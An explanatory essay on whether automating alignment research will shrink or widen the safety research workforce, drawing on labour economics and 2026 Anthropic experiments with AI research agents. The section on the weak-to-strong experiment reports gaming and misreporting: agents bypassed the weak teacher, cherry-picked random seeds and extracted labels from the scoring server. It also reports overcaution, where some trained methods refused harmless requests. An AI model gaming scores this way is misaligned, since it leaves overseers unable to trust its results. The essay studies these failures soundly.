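# Will Automating Alignment Research Concentrate or Broaden the Safety Research Workforce?

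## Who does AI safety research, and what would it mean to automate it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Professional alignment researchers work in AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes. Together with people in related technical work, they make up the small safety research workforce. For several years, some of them have wanted to hand much of their work to AI systems, and they have begun to do this. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write research code, run experiments and search other models for faults.

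Automating alignment research could leave a few senior researchers directing large numbers of agents, with little use for anyone else. It could also make the field so much easier to enter that many more people join. Which outcome is more likely depends first on what the job consists of.

### From a question to a paper

One example of safety research is a project on weak-to-strong supervision. People may soon have to train models more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will then be wrong. Researchers cannot yet study this directly, so they use a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of questions, making some mistakes, and a larger, stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model may copy the mistakes, or it may perform better than the weak one.

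A researcher on this project starts by cutting the question down to something answerable, say whether the strong model does better if training lets it disagree with labels it finds implausible. Then come the choice of models and datasets, the training code, and the runs themselves, which can take hours or days. In the meantime there are transcripts to read, the written outputs of earlier runs, in case the strong model has picked up the weak model's habits and missed the task. When the runs finish, the researcher works out a score, the share of the performance gap that the strong model has recovered:

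$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of the questions right, and the strong model gets 90 percent after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75 percent after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap. The researcher then decides what to run next and repeats the loop, perhaps many times, before writing a paper on what the results imply for people who supervise a model stronger than they are.

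In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed Jan Leike, who then co-led a team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of work. The first is implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, which is ordinary machine learning engineering, much the same as the work that makes models more capable. The second is working out which experiments are worth running, which is specific to alignment. Leike thought there was a great deal to gain in the second, because experts disagree so much about which directions are promising. He expected AI to get good at the engineering whatever alignment researchers did, and saw their job as automating the rest.

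### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Raising the recovered gap on a fixed dataset is a crisp task because it has clear criteria for success, and two people who disagree can rerun the code. Experts can look at the same evidence and still disagree about whether a weak model is a good enough substitute for a human supervisor, so judging that is a fuzzy task. Some researchers doubt that the recovered gap captures what is hard about the problem, and rerunning the same experiment would not persuade them.

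The two are less distinct than their names suggest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check only whether a metric improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct, and they have a good record of doing so. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they have neither experiments nor proofs to rely on, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. A lot of alignment research looks to Carlsmith like normal science, so he is fairly hopeful about automating that part and then using it to help with the conceptual part.

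*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) is more pessimistic. A few areas have benchmarks, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. But the properties people most want from an aligned system, such as not deceiving them and not seeking power, are hard to define and harder to score. Even well-defined work involves subjective judgement, because whoever writes the analysis code decides what to plot and which odd result deserves a second look.

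On some fuzzy tasks, people also make systematic errors when judging the result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call these hard-to-supervise tasks and argue that alignment research contains many of them. Asking more experts helps with an ordinary fuzzy task because their mistakes partly cancel out, but it does not help much when they all err in the same direction.

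### How many people do this work

About 300 people worked on technical AI safety research in 2022, and about 600 in 2025. In 2025, about 500 more did non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one.

These figures are less precise than they look. They come from a list of organisations compiled by hand. The compiler searched the web for names, with the help of an AI research tool, and guessed the number of safety staff at each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The technical list for 2025 had 70 entries. More than three quarters had ten people or fewer, and the largest, the UK's AI Security Institute, had 50.

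These estimates can be far off. The list gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI ten people, but someone who works there would have estimated about 18. One organisation appeared twice. Readers pointed out that the list left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research without calling it that. The list also overcounts, since not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but the people who examined it most closely thought undercounting was the larger problem. One of them noticed that the estimates for past years rose with each new version, and thought the true current figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the list's, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. The compiler attributed part of the rise in past years' estimates to a change of method.

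Growth is hard to estimate for the same reasons. A curve fitted to the data gives annual growth of 21 percent for people and 24 percent for organisations. But the method counts each organisation's 2025 staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early headcounts and lowers the estimated growth rate for people. Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years would be growth of 26 percent a year, though some of that increase comes from a more thorough search.

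No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. The closest is a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The 2025 list had 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, and the 2026 tally has about 200. The column almost certainly uses "safety" more broadly, since a thirteenfold rise in a matter of months is not believable, and according to the summary it doesn't define the word. With counts this loose, the field could easily grow or shrink by a fifth without anyone noticing for a year.

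### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Headcounts also lump together people who do quite different jobs. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, distinguishes three types. These come from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues), which draws on 31 anonymous interviews in 2024 with researchers, funders and heads of organisations.

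Iterators are strong experimenters. On the weak-to-strong project, an Iterator would test many variants, predict each result, and know what to run next as soon as a machine is free. Connectors link experiments to theory and use their own ideas about the problem to decide what is worth studying. A Connector might have come up with the weak-model substitute. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their main strength is managing people and projects. MATS describes its own research managers this way. The types are loose, and experienced people tend to grow into more than one.

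These roles matter for automation because they differ in how people learn them and in who gets to make decisions. Iterators were the most sought after in 2024, when the safety teams at the big AI companies had long backlogs of experiments and wanted people with very strong software skills to clear them. An organisation can give someone with proven technical ability a problem and some colleagues, and have a useful Iterator fairly soon. Connectors take far longer to develop because they refine their ideas through years of reading and argument, and nobody has a reliable way to spot them early. Yet few organisations wanted to hire one, because most small safety organisations exist to pursue the vision of a single Connector, usually the founder, and have little use for a second vision. So even before agents arrived, a small number of people chose the questions that a larger number worked on.

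Agents have taken on Iterators' work first. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, reported that demand for Iterators was already starting to shift, partly because coding agents were lowering the engineering barrier.

### The plan to have AI do it

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI set the goal of building an aligned AI system that could help solve all the other alignment problems. Leike argued that same year that the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, and that judging an idea is often easier than having it. On this argument, an AI system only as good as human experts would be enough to start with, because an organisation could then buy computing power instead of having to find more researchers.

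Leike called such a system a minimum viable product for alignment. Carlsmith adopts the term and distinguishes it from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. The distinction matters a lot for the workforce because a company could have AI that does every task as well as the best experts and still employ people to check its work.

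In July 2023 OpenAI started a programme based on this idea. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction, and then use it to work on aligning superintelligence.

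Leike told Filan that he pictured AI taking over one type of task from everyone on the team, then the next, until it did 99 or 99.9 percent of them, rather than replacing team members one at a time. If people had to do only 1 percent of the work on each project, the same people could work on a hundred times as many projects, and at 0.1 percent a thousand times as many, as long as the AI's share never held them up. At 1 percent, a laboratory could choose to keep all its staff and do a hundred times the research, or do the same research with a hundredth of the staff. Leike wanted people to stay in control of what the AI systems were doing, but acknowledged that this might require very different skills from the team's.

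OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. By that August, nearly half the staff who had once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, had left the company, according to a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Leike went to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where he pursued a more gradual version of the plan. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that during the previous year Claude had taken over writing almost all the research code, standard jobs such as running evaluations, the search for misaligned behaviour in other models, and most of the reading of transcripts. He thought the bottleneck might turn out to be research taste, the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in.

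OpenAI now has the broader target of automating AI research in general. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen. Lermen expects automation to speed up capabilities work more than alignment work because capabilities are much easier to score.

### What "concentrate" and "broaden" could mean

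People who argue about whether automation will concentrate the field often have different things in mind. They may be thinking of headcount (the number of people paid to do the research), the entry threshold (the expertise a person needs to do the hardest task still left to people), how many people choose the research questions, or how the work is spread across organisations.

These can easily change in different directions. Imagine a field of 600 people in 70 organisations, where 100 of them choose the questions. Agents take over coding and running experiments. Three large companies, which can afford the computing power, hire 400 people who read results critically but could never have written the training code. The smaller organisations lose 100 people in total, and half of these organisations close. The field now has 900 members and is easier to enter than before. But 20 research leads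 at the three companies choose nearly all the questions, and most of the other 880 people work on those questions.

The reverse could also happen. If 200 veterans each left to found an organisation with a few agents and no junior staff, and the other 400 people lost their jobs, more organisations would exist and more people would be choosing research questions than ever. But the field would be a third of its former size, and hardly any newcomers could get into it.

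## How does automating part of a job change who can do it?

Both of those imagined fields start with agents taking over some of a researcher's tasks and leaving the rest to people. Many other jobs have already been through something similar. In the four decades after 1980, for example, computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks and of stock and inventory clerks. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from about 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks grew from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

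Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the jobs of accounting clerks and inventory clerks changed in opposite ways because computers took over different parts of them. Computers did the basic bookkeeping for accounting clerks, who kept the problems that needed training. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking after computers took over price calculations and record keeping, the hardest parts of their job.

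### The hardest task left

Autor and Thompson, both at MIT, put every worker and every task on a single scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise $e$ can do a task of difficulty $t$ only if

$$e \ge t$$

A job is a bundle of tasks, and each person in the job has to do all the tasks that machines don't. Someone who can do only nine of the ten tasks left to people produces nothing. A more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, and more, so the entry threshold is a single number, the difficulty of the hardest task left to people. Every job also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and no machine takes over.

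If a machine takes over part of a job, workers spread their time over the remaining tasks and produce more. If it takes the hardest tasks, people who could not have done the job before now qualify. They move in from lower-paid jobs, and the competition brings pay down even though each worker produces more. If it takes only easier tasks, nobody new qualifies, and the people already in the job earn more because they produce more.

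In the full model, where machines automate progressively harder tasks, pay rises as automation approaches the job's hardest task, then drops abruptly once that task is automated.

Suppose people's expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the hardest task left to people requires expertise of $h$, the share who qualify is $1-h$. A research job whose hardest task requires 0.8 is therefore open to 20 percent of people. If AI takes over everything above 0.6, that share doubles to 40 percent. If AI instead takes over everything below 0.6, the hardest task still requires 0.8 and the same 20 percent qualify. But someone may now have to check the agents' output, and if that new task requires 0.9, only 10 percent can do the whole job.

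Automating the hardest task lowers the threshold only to the level of the next hardest. If the job also has a task at 0.79, automating the one at 0.8 allows just ten more people to do the job. An AI system could do nearly all of a job and barely lower the threshold.

AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) add this to the model in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. If an AI assistant brings the 0.8 task down to 0.7, 300 people qualify. To estimate how much this happens in practice, they had language models rate 19,265 tasks across 923 occupations, with and without AI help. They warn that such ratings are hard to validate.

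Their estimates suggest that the assumption of evenly spread expertise fits poorly at the top of the scale. Few people are close to qualifying for the most demanding jobs, so even a large drop in the expertise required lets in only a small part of the workforce. But a small part could be plenty for a field as small as safety research. One in 10,000 people in a workforce of 100 million is 10,000 people, more than eight times the highest estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2025.

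### Shrinking without a higher threshold

In their introduction, Autor and Thompson predict that losing the easier tasks will leave fewer people qualified to be accounting clerks. The worked example doesn't support a claim this strong. Under the rule that $e$ must be at least $t$, anyone who can do the hard tasks still qualifies after the easy ones are gone.

Their formal result is weaker. As automation takes over more of a job's easier tasks, employment in that job stays constant. It falls only relative to jobs that have just lost their last expert task, where employment jumps. For example, if two jobs have 100 people each and automation takes over the last expert task in one, 30 newcomers might join that job from elsewhere. The other job would still have 100 people and the same threshold, but its share of the total would fall from 50 percent to 43 percent.

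The model does allow the number of people in a job to fall in absolute terms, but only after the job has lost all its expert tasks and its threshold can go no lower. Automation then opens up other jobs in which machines make each worker more productive, and people gradually leave for those.

Neither of these explains the accounting clerks, who still had expert tasks and whose number fell by half a million while total US employment grew. The clerks may also have picked up new, harder tasks, which would raise the threshold just as the checking task does. Or perhaps each clerk's output grew faster than the demand for bookkeeping, so employers needed fewer clerks regardless of how many people qualified. Autor and Thompson assume that the second possibility doesn't occur, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is a plausible alternative.

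Training more people would help if harder tasks drove clerks out, but if demand ran out, training would only produce more qualified people without jobs.

### The evidence from 303 occupations

To test the model, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise each task takes by scoring the words in its description. The descriptions came from two US government catalogues of occupations, dated 1977 and 2018. Specialists have their own vocabulary, so a rare word that appears in only a few subjects suggests an expert task. "Luminance", for instance, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". Some rare words, such as "mop", don't indicate training, so the scores also use a list of words that fourth-grade pupils know. A task's score is the average over its words, and a job's score is the average over its tasks.

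They then compared the two catalogues using a model that turns each description into numbers representing its meaning. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as added.

This method averages over all of a job's tasks, but entry in the model depends on the hardest one. Removing easy tasks therefore raises the average even when the hardest task hasn't changed. The method also measures work poorly when people describe it in vague, everyday words. Managers' tasks include "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency", which score low, and among managers a higher score went with lower pay. Deciding which experiment to run would probably score low too.

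Even so, the main predictions hold across the 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When a job's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between occupations, its pay rose by about 18 percent relative to other jobs. When the score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, employment fell by about 5 percent.

The number of tasks had a separate effect. In jobs that gained 10 percent more tasks, employment grew by about 14 percent and pay rose by about 3 percent. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay that applies the model to AI, Autor and Thompson write that a change in the number of tasks alters the demand for workers, while a change in expertise alters the supply of people who qualify. A job can therefore become easier to enter and still employ fewer people. On the estimates from the 303 occupations, employment would shrink by about 9 percent in a job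 that lost a tenth of its tasks and a tenth of a standard deviation of expertise.

The cases fit the pattern, though some fit less neatly than they first appear to. In lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) report that the number of proofreaders fell by 60 percent between 1980 and 2018, while their pay rose by 44 percent. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by 249 percent. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson attributes this to satellite navigation, which made deep knowledge of local streets unnecessary. But ride-hailing apps arrived in the same years, and drivers' pay fell only in relative terms, rising by 16 percent compared with 20 percent in other occupations.

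These results may be a poor guide to any one job, because changes in expertise alone account for only about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth between occupations and less than 4 percent of the variation in pay growth. Evidence is also limited on what happens when jobs gain new expert tasks, such as checking the work of agents. Jobs that gained expert tasks did pay more, but the estimated effect on employment is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

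Jobs change for many reasons besides automation, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if it had only lost all its routine tasks. These calculated changes predicted changes in pay well, but had no clear relationship with employment until they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Those four fit the model poorly because it assumes that every job keeps some work that machines can't do. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", which seems right.

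Some newer evidence comes from generative AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who used the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. Advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where automation lowered it.

### More than one kind of expertise

A single scale of expertise works reasonably well for clerks, but less well for a field that employs both very strong programmers and people whose main strength is knowing which questions matter, because neither group can do everything the other can.

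*The Turing Valley* (2024) measures knowledge on two scales, and a person or an AI system can solve a problem only with enough of both kinds. Suppose a research problem needs 0.8 in programming and 0.5 in judgement. If the two skills are independent and each is evenly distributed from 0 to 1, 20 percent of people can program well enough and 50 percent have good enough judgement, so 10 percent can solve the problem alone. If an AI system supplies the programming, 50 percent can solve it. With a single scale, the share would rise from 20 percent to 50 percent. The gain is larger with two scales because they allow for people with excellent judgement who never learned to program.

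The gain depends on AI being strong where those people are weak. If an AI system took over the judgement and left the programming to people, the share would rise only from 10 percent to 20 percent.

Hosseini and Lichtinger relax the single scale of expertise in another way, by estimating how long it takes to retrain from each occupation to every other. A nurse can retrain as a doctor far more easily than as a lawyer, even if medicine and law need about the same expertise overall. When they model AI as a cut in these retraining times, about 80 percent of the long-run effect on wages arrives within nine years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI. If lower barriers bring outsiders into safety research soon, the first will probably be people from neighbouring fields, such as machine learning engineers, who have the least to learn.

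### Automation from the top

In Autor and Thompson's equations, machines automate the easiest expert tasks first, then harder ones. If AI followed this order in safety research, junior work would disappear first, and the expertise needed to do the job would stay the same until almost all the tasks had been automated.

The general model allows tasks to be automated in any order, and *Beyond Job Displacement* gives historical examples of machines starting with the hard part. Early factories put handloom weavers, who had spent years learning their trade, out of work and needed people for simple, gruelling tasks. At Amazon's warehouses, software first took over most of the thinking, and many people could do the work that remained. The company is now trying to automate the physical work as well, which could leave fewer and more technical jobs. Automation can therefore make the same occupation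 easier to enter in one decade and harder in the next.

Software engineering is the example closest to safety research. Senior engineers regard writing standard code and routine debugging as the easy part of their work, so they gain when AI does it. For junior engineers, writing code that works is the part that takes expertise. Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower entry-level pay, but think employment might rise as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field.

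The argument about junior engineers holds only if there is still a job to do once AI writes the code. Someone who knows what to build is useful to an employer only if its current engineers don't know it just as well. It is a separate question which parts of alignment research are expert in this sense, and the answer could differ between two people on the same team.

### When cheaper research means fewer researchers

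The model's employment results also depend on demand. Autor and Thompson assume that when a job's output gets cheaper, people buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises. In economists' terms, they assume that the elasticity of demand is above 1, which means roughly that a 1 percent fall in price raises purchases by more than 1 percent.

Suppose AI makes each researcher $k$ times as productive, and employing a researcher costs $c$ times as much once the bill for computing power is included. A given amount of research then costs $c/k$ times what it used to. With a constant elasticity $\varepsilon$, buyers want $(k/c)^{\varepsilon}$ times as much research. Each researcher now produces $k$ times as much, so

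$$\frac{\text{researchers after}}{\text{researchers before}} = \frac{(k/c)^{\varepsilon}}{k}$$

For a field of 600 people and a fourfold gain in productivity, this gives the following headcounts.

| Elasticity of demand | Cost per researcher unchanged | Cost per researcher doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 212 |
| 1 | 600 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 1,200 | 424 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 600 |

When the elasticity is 1, buyers spend the same total as before. If the cost per researcher hasn't changed, that money still pays for 600 people, who do four times as much research. If computing power has doubled the cost per researcher, it pays for 300 people, who do twice as much research as the original 600. In that case, a fourfold gain creates jobs only if the elasticity is above 2, which is a demanding condition. Higher salaries reduce headcount in the same way, and the model predicts higher salaries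 wherever AI takes over the easy tasks without changing the threshold.

Donors, companies and governments pay for safety research, which has no mass market where lower prices bring in new customers. Nobody seems to have measured how these funders respond to its price. A foundation that gives away a fixed sum each year behaves as if its price elasticity of demand were 1, as does a government institute with a fixed budget, at least until its next budget. A company that needs a set list of safety tests before it can release a model has an elasticity close to 0 for those tests. If its staff become four times as productive, a quarter of them can complete the list.

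There are also reasons to expect a stronger response. Leike thought in 2022 that the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, which suggests that researchers could easily use a fourfold gain. Donors who held back because projects were slow might give more once they could see results within a month. But good ideas increase headcount only if someone pays to test them.

New regulation, a serious accident or a much more capable model could also lead buyers to want more safety research, even if it got no cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unchanged costs, the fourfold gain would cut the field from 600 people to 300. To keep all 600 employed, buyers would have to want twice as much research at any given price.

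The table takes the gain per researcher as given, but an organisation can also choose how many people to combine with its agents. According to *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026), whether cheaper machines help or hurt workers depends on how two elasticities compare. One measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price for the final product, and the other measures how easily employers can substitute machines for people. If a laboratory can easily replace a researcher with more agents, demand for research has to respond very strongly before cheaper agents lead to more hiring.

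### A few experts for the hard problems

So far we have assumed that everyone in a job must be able to do its hardest task. In research groups, though, a junior researcher who gets stuck usually asks someone senior. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) showed why this arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out who can solve a problem. Most people learn to handle the common problems and pass the unusual or harder ones to specialists.

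Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to a model of this kind. Problems vary evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1, so a worker with knowledge $z$ can solve a share $z$ of them alone. The rest go to an expert, and each request takes up a fraction $h$ of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. The number of workers one expert can support, $n$, satisfies

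$$h \times n \times (1-z) = 1$$

If each request for help takes a tenth of an expert's time and workers solve 60 percent of problems alone, one expert can support 25 workers. If they solve 90 percent alone, the expert can support 100. The workers can be people or agents, so as agents improve, each expert can direct more of them.

Who benefits depends on how good the agents are and what organisations let them do. Ide and Talamàs first consider agents that work independently and know about as much as ordinary workers did before AI. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can direct large numbers of cheap agents. The least knowledgeable lose because they compete with agents for routine work and get help from less able experts, since the best experts have moved to directing agents. If the agents know as much as the experts did, the most knowledgeable people still gain, and the least knowledgeable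 also gain because they can get expert help cheaply. Some of the weaker human experts go back to routine work.

If the agents can only give advice, the least knowledgeable workers gain the most. They keep their jobs and can solve problems they couldn't solve before. But total output is lower than with agents that work alone, so an organisation that cares mainly about output has a reason to prefer those.

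None of this predicts how many people will work in safety research. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and agents can do, so nobody in their model is ever unemployed. For safety research, this amounts to assuming that funding never limits hiring.

They also assume that a worker who can't solve a problem asks for help. An agent that confidently reports a wrong answer doesn't ask, so an expert may have to check all the agents' work. If checking each agent's work takes a tenth of an expert's time, one expert can support only ten agents, however good they are.

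The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from an older kind of hierarchy, the law office. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) estimated that dividing work between senior and junior lawyers raises the output of US law offices by at least 30 percent. It also widens the earnings gap, so that lawyers at the 95th percentile earn 4.8 times as much as the median lawyer, compared with an estimated 3.7 times without the hierarchy. Garicano and Hubbard call these effects substantial but not dramatic, because lawyers' problems are diverse and the solutions are usually customized. Much of alignment research is similar, which might limit how widely a few people can apply their expertise.

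A hierarchy lets more people into the field when the checking task requires a level of 0.9. If everyone must be able to check, only 100 of the thousand people qualify. If those 100 do the checking for everyone, the 300 people between 0.6 and 0.9 can work alongside them, so the field has room for 400. Agents that work at the level of 0.6 could then take over the routine part of those 300 people's work. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the top experts then go to direct agents, and the most knowledgeable of the ordinary workers move up to help the people who know least. But if moving up also requires being able to check other people's work, and checking takes 0.9, none of the 300 can move up.

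## Which alignment research can AI agents already do on their own?

How well these models fit safety research depends on which tasks agents can do without help. The most direct evidence comes from two Anthropic experiments in 2026. In each, people set a score for the agents to raise, and the agents chose the methods, wrote the code, trained models and decided what to try next.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical research (running experiments towards a given aim), conceptual research (working out what the aim should be and how to measure it), and direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned. Empirical research seems to him the most obvious fit for current AI. The April experiment was empirical research and the August one was close to direct alignment work, but neither gave the agents conceptual work to do.

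### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the weak-to-strong problem and scored them from 0 to 1 on the share of the performance gap they recovered.

Both models were small. The weak one had half a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, but it posted its findings to a shared forum and could copy the other agents' code. The agents didn't have the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server for scoring as many times as they wanted.

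Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best attempt recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training.

The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents also had unlimited submissions, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test data, which inflates their final score by an unknown amount.

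Some of the gain carried over to other tasks, though, which would not happen with luck of that kind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The coding result was still about double the best human-tuned one. The second method the researchers tried recovered 0.75 on maths but made coding worse, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

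Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the weak labels are wrong for different kinds of example, combines this with the strong model's own guesses, and retrains the model on the corrected labels. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the full report it had recovered only 0.78 of the gap on the chat task, so nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The null result comes from one idea, which the researchers think they may have implemented poorly. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents started with.

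The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, one agent ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the programs instead. Others tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a training run's starting conditions, and kept whichever scored best by chance.

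In the most elaborate trick, agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. If it did, the new label was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least certain about. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

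Besides the score, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, all nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers. More detailed guidance made the agents do worse, whether it was a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

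### Ten failures and a loop for fixing them

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, because a single well-chosen one might make the agents look more capable than they are. All ten were common kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. The agents had to train each failure out of a small open model without making the model much less capable.

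Before each run, four "librarian" agents surveyed the research literature. Five agents then worked on the same failure in parallel, each repeating the following loop for up to 48 hours:

1. Read the survey and the leaderboard of earlier results, search the web, and rank a few candidate methods.
2. Write a short paper describing the chosen method, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude, which rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies behaviour from a stronger model.
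4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, and post the score and the code where the other agents can use them.

For each benchmark, the evaluator worked out how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

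A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 percent.

An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), reports the best result for each failure.

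| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in adversarial disguise | 67% |
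| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
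| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise their scores on these benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues ran three further tests. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and on all ten the top method beat the untrained model. They applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and a judge model scores the replies. The trained models were safer in almost every comparison.

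The hidden benchmarks make this much stronger evidence than the April score. But the training lowered the models' scores for following precise instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because, with 200 test prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The check therefore ruled out a collapse in the models' abilities, but not a smaller loss.

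The results also depended on having several good benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, the agents closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other. Teams that worked from a single jailbreak benchmark also produced methods that transferred poorly, and some of their highest-scoring methods taught the model to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

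### Agents against 28 experienced researchers

To compare the agents' ideas with people's, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it in the same way as the agents' methods.

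The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

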